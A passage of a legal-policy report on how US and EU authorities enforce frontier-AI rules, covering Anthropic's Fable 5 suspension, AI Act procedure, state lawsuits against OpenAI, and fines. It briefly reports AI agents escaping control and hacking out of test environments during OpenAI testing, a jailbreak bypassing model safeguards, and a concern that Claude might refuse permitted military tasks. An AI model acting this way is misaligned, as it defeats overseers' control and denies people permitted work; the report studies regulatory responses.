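Anthropic released two closely related models on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was for vetted partners, while Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards against misuse. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

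The legal basis was export control, which normally limits transfers of sensitive goods and technology abroad but can also cover transfers to foreign nationals inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It said the technique had been used to find only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new release, because no developer can prevent all jailbreaks.

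This is the company's account of evidence that the government did not publish. The concern had some basis, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, and a thorough jailbreak could have given the public abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. The company also accepted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Its strongest complaint was about procedure, since it supports letting the government block unsafe releases if the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

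By 27 June, Commerce had allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls in a letter of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Officials gave two different explanations. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* cites a review of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. More vaguely, Lutnick also said that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune.

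There is less evidence of a political motive here than in the Pentagon's case. A different department acted, it cited a technical concern, and it reversed itself quickly. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. But without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a cautious response to a real danger or pressure on a company that was suing the government.

The measure also affected users outside the United States. The European Commission said that such emergency measures should not discriminate against partners and allies, according to Insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*. Washington makes much the same complaint about EU fines.

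The table compares the federal actions. None was a non-compliance finding.

| Action | Legal basis | Stated concern | Breach alleged? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation | Section 3252 | Sabotage or subversion of military systems | No | A court ruled it unlawful |
| Pentagon designation | Section 4713 | Claude might refuse permitted military tasks | No | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |
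| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | National security, apparently a jailbreak | None made public | Lifted after 18 days |

These are evidence, of varying quality, that parts of the government regarded Anthropic or its models as a risk. Journalists and customers could easily mistake any of them for proof that the company had broken a safety rule. An AI regulator that cited the Pentagon's designation in a case under SB 53 or the AI Act would still have to prove a breach from the beginning.

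### Which safeguards help

Independence is the usual protection against political pressure, but the AI Office lacks it. EU data protection law requires national authorities to be fully independent, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission. The Commission also runs trade policy, so trade concerns can influence its enforcement decisions, as the delay to Google's fine illustrates. In the United States, Congress designed the FTC to be independent, but President Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. State attorneys general don't answer to the president, but they can face political pressure from voters.

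Published criteria help guard against political pressure when they are narrow enough to rule some cases out. Section 3252 refers to an adversary and sabotage, which gave Judge Lin a standard that Anthropic plainly did not meet. The appeals court read section 4713 as covering a supplier's restrictions whatever the motive, so the same facts satisfied it. The AI Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is also broad, and more detailed guidance from the European Commission would make it harder to treat two similar companies differently.

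Written reasons are more useful if officials have to produce them before the decision. Michael's memorandum came three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the outcome. Seventeen former national security officials called this sequence "the hallmark of pretext" in a court filing, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The rule did not prevent the decision. It did leave a dated document that Lin could compare with officials' public statements, whereas the export control order left much less to examine.

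The AI Act sets no deadline by which regulators must act. A deadline would help prevent delays like the one over Google, but it would do less to counter pressure to bring a case. The currency designations also suggest that politicians can influence decisions made on time.

Having several enforcers makes it harder to suppress a case completely. If the FTC closed its inquiry, California's lawsuit would continue. The federal campaign against state laws matters partly because a single national regulator would give a president one office to influence instead of many. But each additional enforcer is another official who might bring a weak case for publicity. In Europe, only the Commission enforces the AI Act against model providers.

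Courts protected Anthropic, but slowly. Lin's first order came within a month of the designation, but her final ruling took almost six months, and the case in Washington is still open. The export controls ended before any court had ruled on them. A smaller company might not have survived that long, or might have given in before suing.

Courts are also much better at reviewing action than inaction. A developer can challenge a fine or a designation, but the public has little chance of challenging a regulator's decision to quietly drop a case. The US Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. In the EU, an outsider who challenges a decision usually has to show that it affects them directly and individually. Pressure to suppress a finding is therefore harder to detect and correct than pressure to make one. Regulators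 could reduce the problem by publishing their reasons when they close an investigation and recording any contact about it from ministers, commissioners or the White House.

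## From preliminary findings to a decision or settlement

A developer gets a formal chance to respond, to the Commission in Europe or in court in the United States, before anyone can rule that it broke the law. By early December 2026, no AI Act case had reached that stage, and the state lawsuits against OpenAI were still far from trial.

### The right to reply in Brussels

Under Article 6 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission must end any proceedings it opens with a formal decision, even when it finds no grounds for a fine. If a downstream company's complaint started the case, the Commission must hear that company before closing the case.

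If the evidence holds up, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. Article 101(2) of the AI Act requires this before any fine, so the provider knows what to answer. In competition cases, EU courts do not let the Commission rely on an objection the company had no chance to address, and they would probably treat AI cases the same way. For instance, if the findings accused OpenAI only of poor risk assessment, the Commission would have to send further findings before fining it for poor security.

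The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. It can ask for more time only before the deadline passes, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply can't exceed 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, which protects a small office from excessively long submissions by well-funded companies. The limit still allows well over 30,000 words, and annexes don't count towards it if they contain only evidence and are proportionate.

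Three weeks is short for a technical dispute, since a developer might want to rerun an evaluation to show that the Commission misread the results. The regulation also does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies in EU competition cases can request.

### Who sees the evidence

Once a provider has received the preliminary findings, it can ask for the file, because it can't answer them properly without seeing the evidence behind them. The Commission must give it every document that the findings mention, with confidential parts redacted.

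The rest of the file normally goes, unredacted, to a small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance. These advisers can't be employees of the provider or tell it what they have read. The Commission must be told if one of them joins the provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation. The advisers have one week to ask the Commission to release a redacted version of a document to the provider, and the Commission will agree only if the document is indispensable to the defence.

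These rules matter because a file on one developer may well contain another's secrets. About ten companies answered the Commission's safety questions in 2026, so a file on OpenAI could include Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's account of how it contains its models. OpenAI's advisers could read those answers if they wanted to show that its rivals took the same precautions, but its engineers could not.

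However, an adviser who finds a doubtful technical claim in a rival's document can't ask the client's engineers about it. This could hurt the defence more in AI than in most industries, because few people outside the leading developers know how those companies train and test their models.

Anyone who supplies a document can claim that parts of it are confidential. The Commission can demand a redacted version and a reason for each claim, and if the supplier doesn't provide them, it can treat the document as not confidential. When it rejects a claim, it must give the supplier a week to object. If the supplier objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing anything. In exceptional cases, it can withhold a document even from the outside advisers, which seems most likely when the document describes something like an unfixed security flaw.

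The provider has no right to see the internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel, so it might never learn what the panel's members said to each other about its model.

### Settling through commitments

Under Article 93(3) of the AI Act, the Commission can end a case without a finding of non-compliance. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

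The wording covers only measures against systemic risk, so a provider couldn't use it to settle a case about a missing training-data summary or a weak copyright policy. The Commission could still choose not to pursue such a case once the provider had fixed the problem.

Commitments can settle a case quickly. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU and promised not to bring it back, and the Commission made the promise binding 105 days after opening the case.

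When the Commission accepts a commitment, it gives up the fine and a ruling on what the law means, and it may also lose some leverage. The Digital Services Act lists breaking a commitment as a ground for a fine, but Article 101 of the AI Act does not. The Commission could argue that a company that breaks a commitment is ignoring a measure the Commission had requested, which Article 101 does cover. If that argument failed, it would have to reopen the case and prove the original breach, perhaps years later. The Commission would therefore be wise to collect most of its evidence before it accepts a commitment.

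### The X and Grok cases

X was the first company to go through the whole procedure under the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings on 18 December 2023, sent preliminary findings on 12 July 2024 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. The preliminary findings took about seven months and the final decision about 17 more, so the time a company has to reply is only a small part of the wait for a decision.

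The fine covered only the more clear-cut parts of the case. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* lists them as deceptive design, a lack of advertising transparency and inadequate data access for researchers. In January 2026, the Commission was still investigating how X handles illegal content, and it widened the same case to include X's switch to a Grok-based recommendation system.

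On 26 January the Commission opened a separate case about Grok. Users had been asking the chatbot to undress people in real photographs, including children, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, more than a week after the surge in requests began. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* reports that the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it submitted the risk assessment the law requires before such a change.

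According to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*, the Commission promised to give the Grok case priority and had already questioned X about Grok in September 2025. More than ten months after opening the case, it had apparently not announced preliminary findings or a decision.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle asks what the law can achieve against more contested content if the Commission can't enforce it in this case, where the illegality is least in doubt.

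The Commission has to prove both that Grok's images were illegal and that X's risk assessment and safeguards were inadequate. X may argue that Grok fell outside the assessment. The Commission would face a similar argument if an AI developer had left its internal tests out of its risk assessment.

### How long an AI Act case might take

Other EU digital cases have moved at very different speeds:

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Time taken |
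|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, design and transparency | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | About 24 months |
| TikTok Lite, rewards | April 2024 | None | Binding commitments, August 2024 | Under 4 months |
| Apple, limits on app developers | March 2024 | June 2024 | €500 million fine, April 2025 | About 13 months |
| TikTok, addictive design and recommendations | February 2024 | February and November 2026 | Apparently undecided | At least 33 months |

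The Apple case fell under the Digital Markets Act, which sets specific rules for the largest platforms and a 12-month target for the Commission. The long TikTok case is closer to what the AI Office will face, because it depends on whether a company properly assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns the app's tendency to lead users down "rabbit holes". Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok had called the earlier findings on addictive design "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them by every available means.

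As a rough guess from this handful of cases, a case about a missing training-data summary might take about a year, and one about risk assessment under Article 55 two years or more. Nobody has yet argued an AI Act case through to the end, and the first will probably take longer because every definition is open to dispute. But the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic before opening proceedings, so part of the work may already be done when a case formally starts.

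The limitation period is unlikely to force a quick decision. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information starts the period again, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The pace of AI development is a bigger problem. A developer can release several generations of models in two years, so a decision may concern a model the developer has already retired.

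### From complaint to trial or consent order

An American case begins with a complaint filed in court. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss it or try to move it to another court. If the case proceeds, it enters discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. A trial follows unless they settle.

Public accounts differ on who first noticed the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Discovery could settle the question through internal messages and sworn testimony.

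Most settlements with a government end in a consent order, which the company agrees to follow, usually without admitting it broke the law. If it later breaks the order, the government can seek penalties for that breach without proving the original case. In this respect a consent order is stronger than a commitment under the AI Act.

Consent orders are especially important to the Federal Trade Commission because it generally can't seek a civil penalty the first time a company engages in an unfair or deceptive practice. The exceptions are cases where the company broke a specific rule, such as the federal rule on children's online privacy, or knowingly did something the agency had already ruled unlawful in a contested case. Otherwise, the agency must first obtain an order and can seek a penalty only if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, paid no penalty when it settled a privacy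 case in 2012, but paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order.

The Supreme Court narrowed the FTC's options further in 2021 by ruling that the agency couldn't use its quickest route to federal court to recover money for consumers. A first federal case about OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety claims would therefore probably end in an order without a penalty. The order could still be demanding, since FTC orders commonly last 20 years.

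State attorneys general face fewer limits. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including the first. A violation counts as wilful even if the company didn't know that its conduct was unfair or deceptive but should have.

New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta shows what a state can win at trial. The state sued in December 2023. A jury found 75,000 violations and imposed a $375 million penalty, and in August 2026 the state won a further order for $567 million to repair the harm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The case took about 32 months from filing to that order, somewhat longer than the Commission took to fine X. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that only Florida and New Mexico rejected an $18 billion settlement of child-safety claims with Meta.

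### Florida's suit against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, makes ten claims under state law. Four are for unfair, deceptive or unconscionable business practices. The other six are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The central accusation is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, although it knew or should have known that the chatbot could encourage self-harm and violence.

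None of the claims alleges a breach of a frontier AI law. The state asks for a jury trial, damages, penalties, and permanent orders barring misleading statements about safety and the collection of young children's data without parental consent.

Florida and OpenAI spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. One of Florida's claims relies on the federal children's privacy rule to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law. OpenAI argued that this made the claim a federal matter and moved the case to federal court on 2 July. Florida accused it of stalling. By mid-September a federal judge had sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). This took more than two months, and the judge did not decide whether ChatGPT is safe.

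On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida.

Much of the state's evidence came from OpenAI's own people. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*, the motion quotes Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member, who saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The motion also quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep control of them.

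OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also called for industry-wide rules. The pause makes the request look less urgent, but it doesn't address Florida's main point, that someone other than OpenAI should decide when the pause ends.

Florida still has two serious problems. The law it relies on allows injunctions effective "throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that such an order could control model development elsewhere. The requested order also doesn't fit the original complaint very well. A court that found OpenAI had misled parents could easily justify corrected advertising or age checks, but would need another reason to supervise the training of every new model. Florida tried to supply one by adding the Hugging Face hack to its motion.

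Even if the judge grants the injunction, that won't be a finding that OpenAI broke the law. The state argues that it only has to show it is likely to win. The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

### The other state suits

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They coordinated their suits, but each filed in its own state court, so eight judges could reach different conclusions about much the same conduct. The states mainly claim that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance. Nebraska also relies on its law on age-appropriate online design, according to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

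These states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show they are aligned with human values. The mismatch between the alleged harm and the requested order is even greater than in Florida. The wording would also be hard to enforce, because a company has to be able to tell whether it is obeying an injunction, and there is no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with human values.

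According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, OpenAI responded that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them, but conceded that no system is perfect.

California's suit of 16 November concerns how OpenAI tests its models, so an order to change those tests would be a natural remedy if the state won. The Associated Press reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it challenges. The suit relies on older laws, but one of them, the Unfair Competition Law, also covers "unlawful" practices, so the state might try to include a breach of SB 53 in its case. A win on other grounds would not be a finding under SB 53. Oregon filed a $2 billion suit against OpenAI over child safety a day after California (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*).

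OpenAI is preparing to list its shares, which gives it a reason to settle some of these cases early. A joint settlement could impose the same safeguards in many states at once, far sooner than separate trials could. Courts would then probably not decide whether OpenAI's safety claims were deceptive.

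## Setting fines and ordering changes

A regulator that has established a breach can fine the developer, seek an order requiring changes, or both. The European Commission could fine a large developer hundreds of millions of euros under the AI Act, while California can seek at most $1 million per violation of SB 53. For the largest companies, an order to withdraw a model could easily cost more than either fine, but the law on such orders is less clear.

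### The maximum fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a fine of at most €600 million. The fixed limit is harsher on small companies, since €15 million is half the annual turnover of a company with a turnover of €30 million.

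California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, with no increase for repeat offenders, according to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). According to Skadden, Illinois has the same maximums as New York and can also penalize developers for failing to have the annual audit done.

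These sums are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies that could be fined. A $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and about 80 seconds for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. Alphabet's maximum fine under the AI Act would be roughly $12 billion if the Commission counts the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so its maximum fine would be much higher than that of a company that sells only AI, even for an identical breach.

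The maximum fine can also change during an investigation. In competition cases, the "preceding" year is the one before the decision, not the one before the breach. If Article 101 is read the same way, a developer whose revenue doubles while the Commission investigates will face a maximum fine twice as high.

Earlier American proposals set higher maximum fines. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million during its passage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that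 needed $500 million of computing power, the fine for a first violation could have reached $50 million.

At the signing of the Illinois law, state Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

### From the maximum to an actual fine

The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the fine must be proportionate but large enough to deter. The AI Act does not specify how to weigh these factors. For the July hacks, duration could matter most. A failure since August 2025 to assess risks would count as a year-long breach, but if the Commission can impose fines only for conduct after 2 August 2026, it might be able to count only a few weeks.

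The Commission also considers commitments the company made in a structured dialogue or under the Code of Practice. If a company promised to monitor its test environments and then ignored the promise, the Commission could treat the breach as more serious, because the company evidently knew about the danger.

The Commission's 2006 guidelines for competition fines start from up to 30% of the company's sales of the product concerned, multiply this by the number of years the infringement lasted, and apply the turnover cap only at the end. The Commission has apparently published nothing similar for AI fines, and the method would be awkward to copy because a company may earn nothing directly from an unreleased model, the kind involved in part of the July incidents.

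Fines can be far below the maximum. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Apple's revenue in its previous financial year was $391 billion, so the fine was a little over 1% of the maximum. One fine under another law is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that a developer would be fined the full 3%.

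In the three American states, the amount of a fine depends on the "severity" of the violation, a term the laws don't define. A judge could consider how much harm followed, how long the breach lasted and whether the company hid it. New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. For example, if Anthropic faced a case there about tests like those it ran in 2026, it could point to its misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, over the internet connection.

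The cap applies no matter how severe the violation is. In California, a developer that failed to report an incident causing $1 billion in damage would face a fine of at most $1 million, or 0.1% of the damage.

### Counting violations

Because the cap on each violation is low, the total fine depends mostly on how many violations there are. SB 53 doesn't define a violation. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The maximum fine would exceed $80 million if a court treated each occasion as a separate departure from OpenAI's safety framework, but would be $1 million if the court treated them all as a single failure of monitoring.

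Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law defines a "subsequent" violation. Suppose a state proves five violations in its first case against a developer. If the second to fifth count as subsequent, the maximum penalty is $13 million. If a violation is subsequent only when it follows an earlier judgment, the maximum is $5 million. A developer would argue for the second reading on the ground that the higher penalty is meant for companies that have already had a warning.

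Under older consumer laws, states can reach much larger totals by adding up small penalties for many violations. New Mexico's $375 million penalty against Meta amounts to $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the laws on which the state bases its case against OpenAI, allows up to $2,500 per violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

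A safety claim that reached a million Californians could therefore expose a developer to $2.5 billion in penalties in theory, though courts have some freedom to choose a reasonable way to count violations. That exposure may be why an attorney general would prefer the older law even where SB 53 clearly applies. The drawback is that the state would be punishing the company for what it told the public, and the failure inside the laboratory might matter only as proof that the statement was misleading.

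### Penalties by the day

A daily penalty settles part of the counting problem in advance and gives a company a reason to fix the breach quickly. New York and Illinois already use one for disclosure statements. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets it at $1,000 for each day a large developer fails to file or to correct false information, plus any fees it owes. The Illinois General Assembly used the same figure in an amended version of its bill. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue that refused for a year to name its owners would owe $365,000, which is less than ten minutes of its revenue. The state could also seek other penalties.

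In September 2026, Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced a federal version, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports penalties of up to $250,000, but describes them once as "per violation, per day" and once only as per day. A company breaking three standards at once could owe up to $750,000 a day under the first description, but only $250,000 under the second.

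Other bills go further:

- The House's FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). State attorneys general who opted in could enforce it alongside the federal one.
- A House bill sponsored by Nathaniel Moran would allow up to $2 million per violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately, as PolicyRisk's *HR9477* describes it.
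- A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, sets a minimum instead of a maximum. The text on Congress.wiki requires a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without meeting its conditions.
- New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would charge up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

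The table shows the most a company could owe for a single violation lasting 30 days, assuming a court counts it once under the existing state laws.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | $1 million |
| New York and Illinois | Penalties available from 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| Warner and Schatz bill | Proposed | $7.5 million |
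| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | $30 million |
| Moran bill | Proposed | $60 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Proposed | $30 million, or $90 million for a later violation |
| S. 2938 | Proposed | No maximum; at least $30 million |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €20 billion | In force | €600 million |

If the current Congress does not pass the federal bills before it ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

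The AI Act is unclear about whether the European Commission can impose daily penalties on model providers. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, and so do the time limits in the Commission's implementing regulation. But the sentence in Article 101 that grants the power to impose penalties covers only fines. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, which would be about €2.7 million a day for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If a model provider ignored a measure requested under the AI Act, the Commission would probably have to go through the procedure for another fine.

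### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company that thinks purely about money if the chance of being sanctioned, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what the company gains from the breach:

*p × F > G*

Here *p* is the probability of a sanction, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain. The economist Gary Becker made this approach to punishment standard in 1968. When regulators miss most breaches, the fine must therefore be several times the gain.

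Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion skips a required safety evaluation, releases its model two weeks early and makes an extra €20 million. The AI Act's maximum fine, €600 million for this company, would deter it if it thought its chance of being fined was above 3.3%. But if the Commission fined it at about the same share of the maximum as it fined Apple, the fine would be roughly €8 million, and the company would still profit from skipping the evaluation even if it was certain to be fined.

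If the company had also promised the evaluation in its framework, California could seek $1 million for a single violation, but that wouldn't deter the company either. Assuming a one-in-four chance of a sanction and treating euros and dollars as equal, the state would have to penalize more than 80 violations at the full amount to deter it.

This arithmetic leaves out much of what a breach can cost. A formal finding could help customers who sue, put off government buyers, and damage a company about to go public, as OpenAI is. The studies of grey-listed countries suggest that a public label can be expensive even without a fine. A small state penalty could therefore deter more than its size implies, provided the state wins publicly rather than settling quietly.

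Other omitted factors weaken deterrence. A fine may arrive years after the gain, when the executives responsible have left or sold their shares. A fine also deters only if the company realises it is choosing to break the law. The OpenAI staff who misjudged the agents' conduct on 5 July would hardly have acted differently under the threat of a larger fine. The threat might have persuaded the company to build better monitoring months earlier, but that effect is less direct and less reliable.

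The formula also compares the fine with the company's gain and leaves out the harm to everyone else. Making a breach unprofitable may be enough in ordinary cases, but not when the breach carries a small chance of catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage afterwards. This is the best argument for giving regulators the power to stop dangerous conduct as well as fine companies for it.

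### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

Article 93 of the AI Act contains the Commission's main powers over conduct. It can request that a provider:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, or Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
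- restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

The Act calls these "requests", but a developer can be fined for ignoring one, so in practice they work like orders. A request must be "necessary and appropriate", which should rule out requiring a developer to withdraw a safe model because its copyright policy is badly written.

The first power doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To request better safeguards in a case like the July hacks, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model first, and it seems not to have evaluated any yet. The wording of the power to restrict a model has no such condition, so limiting a model's sale might be procedurally simpler than requesting a specific repair. A court would probably expect strong evidence before accepting the harsher measure.

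These powers also mostly concern models on the market. The July incidents happened in internal tests, and Article 93 gives the Commission no express power to stop a company from training or testing a model. The Commission might still be able to regulate internal testing by requiring measures to reduce systemic risk, but the company would invoke the Act's research exemption. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would address internal testing more directly. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict AI development by a company whose actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

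Existing American frontier laws are much weaker on ordering changes. The penalty sections in California, New York and Illinois provide only for monetary penalties. An attorney general who wants a company to change its conduct has to rely on another law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court ban an unlawful business practice. New York's Attorney General can seek similar orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law. A breach of a frontier law could be grounds for an order under these other laws.

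Conduct orders can work quickly. After Italy's data protection authority issued one over ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. It restored access about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way for users to object to the use of their data, and a question about their age. OpenAI could see what it had to change and was losing access to a national market in the meantime. A developer ordered to make its agents controllable would not know as clearly what to change.

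A workable order for the July incidents would be narrower. It might require the company to block outside connections during hacking tests, have an independent tester try to break out of the test environment, and review the logs within a set time. An inspector could check all of this without deciding whether the model was safe in general.

### Withdrawing a model whose weights are public

Most customers use a frontier model through the developer's own servers, so the developer can easily withdraw it. Anthropic, for example, switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026.

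Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model. The AI Act defines two terms for AI systems that fit downloaded weights badly: withdrawal, which stops further supply, and recall, which aims to get a product back or disable it. The developer could take down its own copy and ask platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same, but it could not delete copies from private computers. Some popular open-source licences, including Apache 2.0, are also irrevocable for users who follow their terms.

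Withdrawal would still slow the model's spread, and most European businesses would probably stop using a model that the Commission had ordered off the market. National authorities could also act against products built on it. But people who wanted the model for a cyberattack would have little reason to delete it, so the order would have the least effect on the users who most worry regulators. Someone who substantially retrains a copy can also become the provider of a new model, and the Commission would need a separate order for it.

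A proposed American law has the same problem. WLRN reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend or shut them down, which could include cutting off users' access. It is hard to see how a developer could do this for a model whose weights it had already released.

When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, regulatory intervention is most useful before release. An order to postpone publication until the developer finishes a required evaluation only delays the release. After publication, the Commission can mostly just issue warnings and try to limit the damage.

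### Interim measures

The Commission's fastest power is to order interim measures under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, such as keeping a model off the market. This power looks well suited to a release that is days away, though the one-sentence provision leaves several important questions open.

The AI Act's procedure sets no time limit on temporary bans, so a company might have to argue from general principles that a ban had gone on too long. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, interim measures must last for a specified period, which the Commission can renew if necessary.

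The penalty for ignoring interim measures is also uncertain. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but it doesn't mention interim measures under the implementing regulation. The Commission could try to fine the company for the underlying breach, but it would then have to prove that breach in full. Read literally, the regulation also allows interim measures only "before opening proceedings", so if the Commission opened cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have to use Article 93 for any later restriction.

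A developer could also challenge the European Commission's power to ban a model on provisional evidence. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the AI Act that let it adopt "detailed arrangements" and procedural safeguards, but such a ban is much more than a procedural detail. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict models, so the regulation only sets out how to do this urgently. That answer seems reasonable, but it's weaker for a ban that skips the usual steps, and the Commission may prefer not to test it unless the danger is obvious.

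### The growth cap on Wells Fargo

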